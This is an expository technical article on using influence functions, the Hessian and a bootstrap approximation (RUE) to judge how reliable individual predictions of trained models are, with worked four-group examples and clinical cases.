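# Auditing a trained model's predictions with influence functions: gradients, the Hessian and pointwise reliability

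## What a pointwise audit asks

A pointwise audit assesses how far to trust a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model, rather than how accurate the model is on average. One way to do this is to examine how much the prediction depends on particular training data. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, make this possible without retraining the model. They use derivatives of the model's error on its training data to estimate how the prediction would change if one training case had slightly more or less weight.

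Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of death within thirty days of a heart attack, and two patients both get 10%. One is an elderly woman with no complications, and the training data include hundreds of people like her. The other is a younger man who arrived in shock, which is rare, and the data include only a couple of dozen people like him. The developers published the model's accuracy on patients outside the training data, but that figure is an average over the whole test set, so it doesn't show that the man's estimate is less well supported than the woman's.

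The difference in support can be large. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) expressed a prediction's support as the number of identical patients whose average outcome, observed directly, would be as certain as the prediction. In their sample of 1,214 heart-attack patients, 28 had arrived in shock. With a linear model using age and shock, the predictions for those 28 had effective sample sizes between 25 and 28, so telling these patients that their prediction rests on a study of 1,214 people would mislead them.

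A follow-up paper, *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025), fitted five kinds of model to data from 23,034 patients. On patients from other countries, all five had a c-statistic of 0.82 or 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen survivor about 82% of the time. But the effective number of similar patients behind each prediction varied widely. For the neural network it ranged from 2 to 942, with a median of 193, while the random forest's median was 4. These numbers are estimates from 200 refits of each model on simulated outcomes, but estimation error is unlikely to explain differences that large.

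A pointwise reliability score measures how far to trust a single prediction, and is separate from the predicted probability. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, give the example of a classifier that puts a patient's probability of having a tumour at 0.89, while the diagnosis gets a reliability score of, say, 0.7. Some clinical evidence suggests that such scores are informative. In *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease, patients rated low-risk had events substantially more often when the rating was also low-confidence. But low-confidence ratings occurred mostly at intermediate predicted risks, so part of that difference may just reflect differences in predicted risk.

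### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A straight line has two and a large network has billions. The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the true label, for instance as half the squared difference. The goal of training is to find the parameter values that minimize the loss summed over all training cases, usually by taking many small steps in directions that reduce it.

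The gradient of a loss, or of a prediction, is the vector of its first derivatives with respect to the parameters. Every training case has its own loss gradient. Training stops at a minimum of the summed loss, where these gradients add up to zero, though individual gradients need not be zero. A case with a nonzero gradient still pulls the parameters towards values that fit its own label better, so removing that case moves the minimum.

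How far the trained parameters move when a case is added depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss at those parameters. With one parameter, H is a single number. For example, suppose a model predicts the same value for everyone and its loss is half the squared error. The summed loss is then a parabola whose lowest point is the mean of the labels, and its second derivative is the number of training cases. Moving the prediction one unit off the mean raises the loss by 50 if there are a hundred cases, but only by 1 if there are two. Because the parabola is steeper with a hundred cases, adding a case whose label lies 10 units from the mean shifts its lowest point by only about 0.1, compared with 3.3 when there are two.

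*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the Hessian, H, in terms of the "resistance" of the other training points. In a model with many parameters, the loss surface can be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and H records the curvature in all of them. The data barely constrain the parameters along the flat directions, so a prediction that depends on those directions is poorly determined.

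### Thin data and noisy data

Two criteria for a reliable prediction go back to a 1992 neural network design by Leonard, Kramer and Ungar. The density criterion requires the training data to contain similar cases, and the local fit criterion requires the model to have small errors on those cases. The patient in shock does poorly on density. A patient from a large group with widely scattered outcomes would pass on density but do poorly on local fit.

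A pointwise audit depends on how it defines "similar" cases. Distance between inputs is a weak measure of similarity for a deep network, because the network builds its own internal representation of the data and may place two distant inputs close together in it. In *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, Schulam and Saria (2019) therefore use the model's gradients and Hessian to compare cases. They consider two cases alike if the same changes to the parameters would move both predictions.

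A related distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, as in a coin flip. Epistemic uncertainty is limited knowledge of the outcome's distribution, and more information can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure as before a coin flip, but a dictionary would settle it. The paper also borrows the example of a forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or quite unsure about an estimate of 20%. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up, because an extra measurement on each patient can make what looked like noise predictable.

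The two distinctions do not match exactly. Sparse data causes epistemic uncertainty, but large errors on similar cases may come from noise or from a model with the wrong functional form. Noise also adds to epistemic uncertainty, since the mean of four scattered values is a less reliable estimate than the mean of four that nearly agree.

Researchers commonly judge a reliability score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction got a worse reliability score than a randomly chosen right one, and guessing would give 0.5. If the model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the evaluator must first decide how large an error counts as wrong. The c-statistic of the heart-attack models is the same calculation with deaths and survivals in place of wrong and right predictions. A model can have a high c-statistic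 even if its reliability score is no better than chance.

### The question, and what it leaves out

A pointwise audit estimates how much a particular prediction would change if the model had been trained on another sample of the same size from the same population. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) gives a formal version: the variance of the prediction when a random training case is removed and the parameters adjust. This variance is multiplied by the number of training cases.

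Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask the same question of medical models in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. One of their examples is a hypothetical 54-year-old with a traumatic brain injury, whose estimated risk of death or severe disability within six months is 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The risk is high throughout that range, so the uncertainty hardly matters. An interval from 0.081 to 0.891 would give the doctor little guidance. Small differences also matter when an estimate is close to a decision threshold. Another of their patients would accept a prostate biopsy at a risk of 0.05 or more. The fitted equation gives 0.051, but the average over the plausible refits is 0.047, which reverses the advice. Patients with rare combinations of characteristics get the least certain estimates.

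A prediction can pass this test and still be wrong. If a straight line is fitted to a million data points from a curved relationship, fitting it to another million will give almost exactly the same line, with the same errors in the same places. Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into noise, squared bias and variance. The audit estimates variance, which is how much the prediction varies from one training sample to the next. Bias is how far the average prediction over all those samples lies from the truth. Large errors on similar training cases can hint at bias, which is one reason for the local fit criterion, but adding more data shrinks the estimated variance without reducing the bias.

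*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows the failure on artificial data with a known answer. They trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on one side and is simple but noisy on the other. The networks smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so they agreed with one another, and the epistemic estimate stayed low where the predictions were systematically off. The missed structure showed up in the noise estimate instead. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and the same advice applies to an influence-based audit.

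A pointwise audit also takes the modeller's choices and the source of the data as given. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much predictions vary when these change. They trained 59,400 models at each of three sample sizes to estimate the risk of cancer for the same 100 women with ovarian tumours. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients, and 0.04 with 10,000. When the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data also varied, the average span with 10,000 training patients was 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. The c-statistic barely changed, at 0.92 to 0.93. The training data were synthetic, modelled on real patients, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The audit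 aims to measure only the spread from varying the training sample, which can be small even when the spread from modelling choices and data source is large.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) ask how wrong the learned probabilities could be before the predicted class changes. This approach has an advantage when new cases come from a different population, because nobody can measure how much that population differs from the training population without labelled examples from it.

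### What the auditor needs

An auditor using influence functions needs the trained weights, the loss (including any penalty added in training) and the training data. Access to the model's answers alone is not enough. If the data are no longer available, the auditor can use their stored gradients instead, provided the Hessian or an approximation to it was also stored. The loss and the model must be differentiable, which excludes decision trees, for example. The audit does not depend on how the weights were obtained, and Schulam and Saria do not even assume that training reached a minimum.

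Several better-known methods have to be set up before training ends, so someone who receives one finished model can't use them without retraining it. Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with some of its units switched off at random. It keeps switching them off at prediction time and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the predictions. Deep ensembles consist of several networks trained from different random starting points. Bayesian training learns a distribution over the weights instead of a single set.

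Some methods have the advantage of fitting predictions and uncertainty together, but not all of them measure how a prediction would change with different training data. The members of a deep ensemble usually share one training set, so their predictions differ because of their random starts. Jiménez and colleagues compared a ten-member ensemble with networks trained on 20 separately drawn data sets, ten per data set, and found that the ensemble understated the full variance. An influence-based audit covers changes in the data around one trained solution but misses the other solutions that a new random start might have reached.

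The idea behind the audit predates the models it is now used on. The jackknife estimates variance by omitting one observation at a time and recomputing the result. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel proposed giving the observation slightly less weight instead and taking the limit, which replaces the refit with a derivative. Hampel used that kind of derivative to study how robust an estimator is in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977), Cook combined residuals (the gaps between training labels and predictions) with the variances of the predictions to measure each data point's contribution to a fit. Cook and Weisberg warned in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a fitted model may reflect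 the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship. In 2017, Koh and Liang applied the method to neural networks, using approximations that avoid building the full Hessian, and found the training images most responsible for a given prediction. Two years later, Schulam and Saria used the same derivatives to compute a reliability score, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE).

### Four groups

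A data set small enough to check by hand shows how the criteria can give different results. A model sorts cases into four groups and has one parameter per group, which it uses as the prediction for every case in that group. The loss is half the squared error, so training sets each parameter to the mean of its group's labels. The Hessian is a four-by-four diagonal matrix, and each diagonal entry is the number of training cases in that group.

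| Group | Training labels | Prediction | Hessian entry | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 4 | −1, 0, 0, 1 |
| B | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 10 | 4 | −6, −2, 2, 6 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| D | none | undetermined | 0 | none |

New cases from groups A, B and C all get the prediction 10. Group A does best on both criteria. Group B has the same curvature and the same effective sample size of four, so we can tell only from the residuals that its mean is much less certain. Group C has a single case, which sets its own prediction. Its residual would be zero whatever its label, so it is not evidence of a good local fit. In group D the loss is flat, so the prediction is whatever value the parameter had before training.

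## Tracing a prediction to its training points

In the four-group example, you can test a label's effect by deleting it and recomputing the mean. Testing every training case of a large model this way would require retraining the model once per case. The influence function avoids this retraining.

### Deriving the formula

Give one training case, r, a weight w in the summed loss and leave every other case at weight 1. Ordinary training corresponds to w = 1, and w = 0 removes the case. The trained parameters θ now depend on w. Write gᵢ for the loss gradient of case i. Training ends where the total gradient is zero:

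Σ gᵢ(θ) + w gᵣ(θ) = 0, with the sum over all cases except r.

This holds for every w, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to w must also be zero. The weight enters in two places. It multiplies gᵣ, which contributes gᵣ to the derivative, and it moves θ, which contributes the Hessian times the rate at which θ moves. At w = 1 this gives

H (dθ/dw) + gᵣ = 0, and so dθ/dw = −H⁻¹gᵣ.

Removing the case lowers w from 1 to 0. If the rate stayed constant along the way, the parameters would change by

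θ (without r) − θ ≈ H⁻¹gᵣ.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Koh and Liang average the loss over the n training cases instead of summing it, so their Hessian is H/n. Removing a case then changes its weight by only 1/n, so the two factors cancel.

An auditor usually cares about a prediction rather than the parameters. By the chain rule, a small change in the parameters changes a prediction f by the inner product of that change with the prediction's gradient, ∇f. Removing case r therefore changes the prediction by about

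∇f · H⁻¹gᵣ.

Replacing ∇f with the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the change in that loss. Either way, the auditor solves for H⁻¹∇f only once per prediction (fast solvers exist for large models), then takes its inner product with every training gradient.

The same reasoning applies to correcting a label, which amounts to removing the case with its old label and adding it back with the new one. The parameters therefore change by about −H⁻¹(g_new − g_old), where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the loss on that case under the old and new labels.

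### Helpful and harmful points

A training case is helpful to a prediction if removing it would raise the loss on the test case, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training case, so helpful cases have negative influence on the test loss. Some later papers use the opposite sign convention.

Whether a training case is helpful depends on the test label, which an auditor checking a live prediction doesn't have. The auditor can instead trace the prediction itself, which needs no label, or compute the loss as if the predicted label were correct, which shows the training cases that support the model's answer.

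Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a hospital readmission model whose training data they had deliberately skewed. Their data on 20,000 diabetic patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the coefficients did not expose the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the indicator for being a child. But when they traced one of the errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children had pushed the model toward the error, and the fourth had pushed it toward the correct prediction.

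### Residual, similarity and resistance

For logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, Koh and Liang write the formula in a form that shows what makes a case influential. With the sign set for removal, the change in test loss is about

y(test) · y(train) · q(test) · q(train) · [x(test) · H⁻¹x(train)],

where y is a label, x is an input and q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

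The factor q(train) is the size of the training residual. A training case that the model fits with near certainty has almost no gradient, so removing it changes little. The inner product of the two inputs measures how similar the gradients are, since each gradient in this model is a multiple of the input. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for how much the other data limit changes in the parameters, and this limit is weak in directions that few training cases constrain.

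Koh and Liang checked that these factors are necessary by dropping them from the formula when applying it to a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the training residual, many images with almost no influence appeared important. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful to a test 7 and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be either. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were 7s.

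A search for the nearest neighbours in input space misses such cases, because a training input can resemble the test input and share its label but still push the prediction away from that label. For example, a linear model might have two features, one weight for each and half the squared error as its loss. Four of its training inputs are (1, 1), one is (2, 1) and one is (1, 2), and the new case is (2, 1). The inner product of the new case with (1, 2) is 4, which suggests that they support each other, but with the inverse Hessian in between it is −4/17. The four cases at (1, 1) hold the sum of the two weights nearly fixed, so the model raises its prediction for (1, 2) by raising the second weight and lowering the first, which lowers its prediction for (2, 1). If both labels lie above their predictions, training on (1, 2) increases the loss on the new case.

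Training images from a different class can also help a prediction. In a network trained to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that helped most in recognising a particular fish were of dogs.

### The four groups again

Group B has the labels 4, 8, 12 and 16, so the model predicts 10. Suppose the auditor asks what would happen without the 16. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for this case is the prediction minus the label, 10 − 16 = −6. The Hessian entry for the group is 4. The influence function gives an estimated change in the prediction of −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 4, 8 and 12 is 8, so the prediction actually falls by 2.

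The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the case the auditor is removing. The three remaining cases have a curvature of 3, and −6/3 is exactly −2. The auditor can make this correction without recomputing the Hessian by dividing the influence estimate by one minus the case's leverage. The 16 has a leverage of 1/4, since raising that label by one unit would raise the prediction by a quarter of a unit, so the corrected estimate is −1.5/0.75 = −2.

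*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction, known since the 1970s, is exact for every linear regression. It can also change the ranking of training points. In one of the paper's examples, removing the point with the highest leverage changes the prediction most, but the influence function ranks a different point first. For logistic regression the correction is only approximate, and the leverage is p(1 − p) x · H⁻¹x, where p is the predicted probability for the training case. In *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), the correction made a clear difference when the model had many parameters relative to its training cases, but little when cases were plentiful or the penalty on large weights was strong.

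Group C shows that a training case can determine a prediction and still have zero influence. The group's only case sets the prediction, but its residual is zero, so its influence is also zero. Its leverage is 1, so the correction would divide zero by zero. An auditor who looked only at influence would wrongly conclude that the case didn't matter.

Estimating the change in a test loss adds a further source of error, because the loss is a curved function of the prediction. If a new case in group B has the label 14, its loss is 8 with the 16 in the training data and 18 without it, so the 16 is helpful. If the label is 6, removing the 16 lowers the loss from 8 to 2, so the 16 is harmful. The influence function estimates these changes as +6 and −6, while the true changes are +10 and −6. The estimate for the harmful case is exact only because two errors happen to cancel. Using the correct change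 in the prediction, −2, would give +8 and −8, and the curvature of the test loss adds 2 to both.

### Why outliers come first

Outliers and mislabelled cases often rank among the most influential training cases because they tend to have large residuals and therefore large gradients. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues give another reason in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021). The gradient of an unusual case may lie in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, and the inverse Hessian magnifies it. Removing such a case can move the parameters far enough to affect many unrelated predictions.

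Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often the same training images recur as the most helpful ones for different predictions. They used a logistic regression model and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Only 2,704 different training images came up, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. Finding these images is useful for spotting errors in the data, but less useful for explaining a particular prediction, since the same odd image may appear for hundreds of others.

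Their alternative, relative influence, asks which training case could change the test loss most if its reweighting may move the parameters only a fixed distance. Changing the weight of case r by a small amount moves the parameters by that amount times the length of H⁻¹gᵣ. A case with a large effect on the parameters can therefore have its weight changed only a little. The score is

relative influence = (∇L(test) · H⁻¹gᵣ) / ‖H⁻¹gᵣ‖,

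where ∇L(test) is the gradient of the test loss and the double bars denote length. For a given test case, this ranks the training cases by the cosine of the angle between the test gradient and the parameter change. A second version divides by the square root of gᵣ · H⁻¹gᵣ instead, which limits the expected squared change in the loss rather than the distance that the parameters move.

With the first version, the most helpful images for the same test set comprised 8,582 different images, and their labels had an average probability of 0.93. Barshan and colleagues then retrained the model without the top image for each of 100 test cases:

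| How they chose the image | Mean change in test loss | Mean distance moved by the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

Relative influence selected images that affected the test case nearly as much as those selected by ordinary influence, but had about a tenth of the effect on the parameters. In a network that classifies surnames by language, the influence ranking for the Russian name "Vasyukov" consisted of Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, while the relative influence ranking consisted of Russian names ending in "kov".

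The normalisation can hide how much a training point affects a prediction. In a model with one output and a squared or logistic loss, the training residual multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so its size cancels. In group B, the 12 and the 16 get the same relative influence, even though removing the 16 changes the prediction three times as much. Relative influence is therefore better for finding comparable cases, while ordinary influence, with the leverage correction where possible, is better for measuring how much the prediction depends on each one.

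### Adding up over a group

Auditors often want to know about a set of cases, such as all the records from one hospital. The standard estimate is the sum of the individual influences. That makes it easy to search for the most influential set of a given size, because sorting the cases and taking the top of the list is enough. But it assumes that removing one case does not alter the effect of removing the next. Group B shows what can go wrong:

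| Removed from group B | Sum of influences | Sum after leverage correction | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 12 and 16 | −2 | −2.67 | −4 |
| 4 and 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the 12 is removed, removing the 16 changes the prediction more than it would have before. Leverage corrects for the curvature lost by removing each case alone, but not for the curvature lost by removing them together. The effect can be large for near-duplicates. Removing one may change the prediction little because the other still supports it, while removing both can change it a lot.

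Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters in practice. They trained logistic regressions on five data sets and built 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training cases. Some groups were random, but most were meant to make the approximation fail. The cases in each of these groups shared a feature value, had similar inputs or gradients, or all had strongly positive or strongly negative influence on a test case. They then retrained the model without each group and compared the result with the group's summed influence.

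The estimated sizes were often badly wrong, usually too small. The estimated order was much more accurate, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 would mean identical order). The main exceptions to the underestimation were groups whose removal lowered the test loss. For these groups, the curvature of the test loss works in the opposite direction, as in the example with label 6.

Koh and colleagues also applied the method to naturally occurring groups. In a data set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the number of examples a worker contributed did not predict that worker's influence on test performance. In another data set, labelled by simple rules, a rule's influence increased with the number of cases it labelled but not with its accuracy.

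They could not fully explain why the order held up so well, and they constructed artificial data on which the estimated and true effects had opposite signs. Rubinstein and Hopkins later offered an explanation based on leverage. If most cases have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates all their effects by a similar factor, which preserves the order. If leverage varies a lot, the order can fail, as it did on one of their data sets, which was used to classify cats and dogs. The sum of the leverage-corrected influences remained accurate there. An auditor therefore can't assume that the good correlations found in 2019 will hold on a new data set. Those correlations also come from logistic regression, so they don't establish accuracy on deep networks.

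A single Newton step estimates a group's effect more accurately by using the Hessian of the remaining cases, as in the calculation −6/3 above. It is exact when the loss is quadratic, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses how the errors grow for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, many more training cases than parameters and small groups. For random groups much smaller than the number of parameters, d, the Newton step's error is smaller than the influence function's by a factor of roughly √(d/k), where k is the number of removed cases. The paper also proposes an alternative that requires less computation, which multiplies the sum of leverage-corrected influences by n/(n − k) to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed.

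Other recent work models the interactions between cases directly. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the ordinary estimate of the parameter change but include the curvature of the test loss, which adds a term for every pair of cases in the group. Two similar cases with the same label get a positive term, so the method treats them as partly redundant when choosing data to add. On six combinations of data set and model, including small neural networks, its ranking of groups matched the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sum. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits a compact model of how combinations larger than pairs act together.

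## Turning influence into a reliability score

The influence function gives one number per training case, and a reliability score has to combine them. In group B of the four-group example, removing the 4, 8, 12 or 16 changes the prediction by an estimated +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 or −1.5 respectively. These changes add up to zero because the training gradients do so at an unpenalised minimum. Squaring them before adding gives 5, whose square root is about 2.24. Apart from damping, this calculation is resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), which Schulam and Saria derived as an approximation to the bootstrap that takes less computation.

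### Replacing refits with a linear step

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample when only one sample is available. It treats the training set as a stand-in for the population. The analyst draws n cases at random from the n training cases, putting each one back before the next draw, and retrains the model on this resample. After many repetitions, the spread of the models' predictions for a new case estimates the sampling variability. Each resample contains some cases more than once and, if the data set is large, leaves out about 37% of the training cases.

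A hundred resamples require a hundred training runs, which is rarely affordable for a large network. But a resample is just a list of weights saying how often each case came up, such as (2, 0, 1, …), where ordinary training has all weights equal to 1. The derivative of the parameters with respect to case i's weight is −H⁻¹gᵢ. To first order the effects of several changed weights add up, so the refitted parameters are about

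θ* = θ̂ − H⁻¹ Σ (wᵢ − 1)gᵢ,

where θ̂ denotes the trained parameters.

Suppose a resample contains the 16 from group B twice, the 8 and the 12 once, and the 4 not at all. The linear step moves the prediction from 10 to 13, which is the mean of the resampled labels. If the resample instead contains the 16 three times and the other three labels once each, the step still gives 13, but the mean is 12. The step is too large because it uses the curvature for the original four cases, and the group now has six.

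*Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) also expands the bootstrap to first order in the weights and recovers Efron's infinitesimal jackknife estimate of the variance. So RUE takes an approximation that statisticians already had for simpler estimators and applies it to neural networks.

### The algorithm

RUE needs the trained parameters, the Hessian (including any penalty), the gradient of each training case's loss, a damping constant λ and the number of draws, b. It then proceeds as follows:

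1. Add λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. Call the result H̃.
2. Put the training gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and compute A = H̃⁻¹L. Each column of A is the estimated change in the parameters if one training case were removed.
3. Draw n cases with replacement and record how often each came up in a vector w. These counts follow a multinomial distribution.
4. Compute the perturbed parameters, θ* = θ̂ − A(w − 1), where 1 is a vector of ones.
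5. Predict every new case using θ*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 b times. The score of each new case is the standard deviation of its b predictions.

The first two steps take the most computation, but the auditor does them only once. Damping is necessary because training a network usually ends at a point where the loss is nearly flat in most directions and curves slightly downwards in a few, as Dawid and colleagues explain. Schulam and Saria choose λ so that the smallest eigenvalue of H̃ is at least one. Dawid and colleagues applied the algorithm to a network with about a thousand parameters that classifies phases of a quantum system, but they measured the spread of the loss on the new case instead of the spread of the prediction.

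Several later methods use the same linear step. *Ribbon* (Gibson, Tipton and colleagues, 2026) draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives every case a positive weight instead of a whole-number count. It also tunes the overall spread on validation data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) applies bootstrap weights to influence functions for the last two fully connected layers of a network.

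### The large-sample form

If the prediction is roughly linear in the parameters over the distance they move, we can also use a formula to calculate the quantity that the random draws estimate. Let Iᵢ = ∇f(x) · H̃⁻¹gᵢ be the estimated effect of removing case i on the prediction for x. A draw of weights wᵢ then changes the prediction by −Σ (wᵢ − 1)Iᵢ, and the variance of this sum depends on the variances and covariances of the weights.

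Each of the n draws picks a given case with probability 1/n, so the case's count has variance n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n) = 1 − 1/n. The covariance between two counts is −1/n. Schulam and Saria's proof gives the variance as "n/n-1", which appears to be a slip. The counts always add up to n, so their total has zero variance, and the individual variances and covariances must sum to zero. With nine cases, the nine variances of 8/9 add up to 8 and the 72 covariances of −1/9 add up to −8. With variances of 9/8, the total would be 2.125. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) also gives 1 − 1/n. The slip doesn't affect the algorithm, which draws the counts directly, and both expressions approach 1 as n grows.

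With the correct covariances, the variance of the prediction is

score² ≈ Σ Iᵢ² − (Σ Iᵢ)²/n.

Schulam and Saria drop the last term by letting n go to infinity. At an unpenalised minimum, the term is zero for any n because the gradients sum to zero. But if training stopped well short of a minimum, Σ Iᵢ² and (Σ Iᵢ)²/n can be of similar size no matter how large the data set is. When the model has a penalty or training was inexact, Gibson and colleagues therefore subtract the average gradient from each training gradient, which has the same effect as keeping the last term.

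By the chain rule, the gradient of a training case's loss is its residual times the gradient of its prediction, gᵢ = rᵢ∇f(xᵢ). Substituting this into Σ Iᵢ² gives

score² ≈ Σ rᵢ² [∇f(x) · H̃⁻¹∇f(xᵢ)]².

The score is therefore the sum, over the training cases, of the squared residual times a squared similarity. For logistic regression, r is the difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), and f is the log-odds, so the formula gives the spread of the log-odds.

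### Local fit and density

The squared residuals account for local fit. A large error on a training case raises the score of every new case that the model treats as similar to it. Because the similarity is squared, its sign does not matter. In the earlier two-feature example, the cases (2, 1) and (1, 2) had a similarity of −4/17, and they affect each other's scores as much as they would with a similarity of +4/17.

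Density is meant to enter through the similarity. In a group with m training cases the Hessian entry is m, so each squared similarity is 1/m², and the sum over the group is

score² = (mean squared residual)/m.

More cases lower the score, as the density criterion requires. Group B has a mean squared residual of 20 and group A has 0.5, so group B would need 160 cases to get the same score as group A with its four. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a prediction rests on many poorly fitted cases or a few well fitted ones.

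For models in general, Schulam and Saria argue from the curvature of the training loss. If a new case's gradient lies in a steep direction, which the data constrain strongly, the inverse Hessian shrinks it and the score is low. Their conclusion that the score meets the density criterion depends on taking curvature "to be a proxy for density". They illustrate the argument with simulated data and a two-parameter curve, where the training gradients lie mostly along the steep direction.

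### The sandwich variance

In matrix form, the large-sample score is

score² ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀ H̃⁻¹ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ) H̃⁻¹ ∇f(x).

The part between the two prediction gradients is the sandwich variance of the parameters. Statisticians call the inverse Hessians the bread and the sum between them the meat. The meat measures how much the training gradients differ from one another, and the bread converts those differences into changes in the parameters.

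If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correctly specified model, the meat and the Hessian are about equal in large samples, so the meat cancels one of the inverse Hessians and leaves H⁻¹. Statisticians call the sandwich form robust because it remains valid in large samples even when the model has the wrong noise level or functional form, though it still leaves out bias. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* derives the sandwich matrix from leave-one-out retraining, as expected, since the score is built from the estimated effects of removing single cases.

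Giordano and colleagues prove that the linear step with bootstrap weights gives exactly this variance for the parameters. They conclude that the simulation does not improve on the classical normal approximation, and that gaining more from the bootstrap requires at least second-order terms. They add that Schulam and Saria seem not to have recognised this. However, RUE computes each prediction with the full non-linear model, so the spread of its predictions can differ from the formula when the model is noticeably non-linear between θ̂ and θ*. The formula has no sampling noise, whereas a standard deviation from 100 draws has a random error of about 7% if the predictions are roughly normally distributed.

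The formula also shows where the uncertainty comes from, since each training case contributes its own squared influence. In group B, the 4 and the 16 each contribute 2.25 to the total of 5. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* calls this kind of analysis "uncertainty attribution".

### Scores for the four groups

The Hessian of the four-group example has a zero on its diagonal for group D, so it has no inverse. But the groups share no parameters, so the scores for A, B and C can be computed without damping:

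| Group | Prediction | Sum of squared residuals | Squared similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1/16 | 0.35 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 1/16 | 2.24 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | undetermined | no cases | none | 0 with any damping |

Group B's score is more than six times as high as group A's, as an auditor would want. If the auditor scores all four groups together, the rule for choosing the damping gives λ = 1, which raises the Hessian entries for A and B from 4 to 5. A's score falls to 0.28 and B's to 1.79, so damping makes both predictions look more certain but preserves their order.

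C and D are the least well supported groups, and they get the best possible score.

### Why group C scores zero

The formula multiplies group C's high similarity of 1 by a squared residual of zero, so the group's only case adds nothing to the score.

Running the full bootstrap would not solve this. A resample of nine cases omits the one case in group C about 35% of the time, which leaves the parameter undetermined. Every other refit predicts 10. With Dirichlet weights, the case never drops out, so every refit predicts 10. Resampling can only reuse the label already in the data, whereas a new sample from the population would probably have a different label for group C.

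Group C is the extreme case of a more general problem. In linear regression, a training residual equals the error that the model would make on that case if trained without it, multiplied by one minus the case's leverage. Leverage is highest where data are sparse, so the residuals understate the error most in the places where the score most needs them. In a group of m cases the leverage is 1/m. If the labels are independent with a noise variance of 1, the group's mean has a variance of 1/m, whereas the expected squared score is (m − 1)/m²:

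| Cases in the group | Variance of the mean | Expected squared score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

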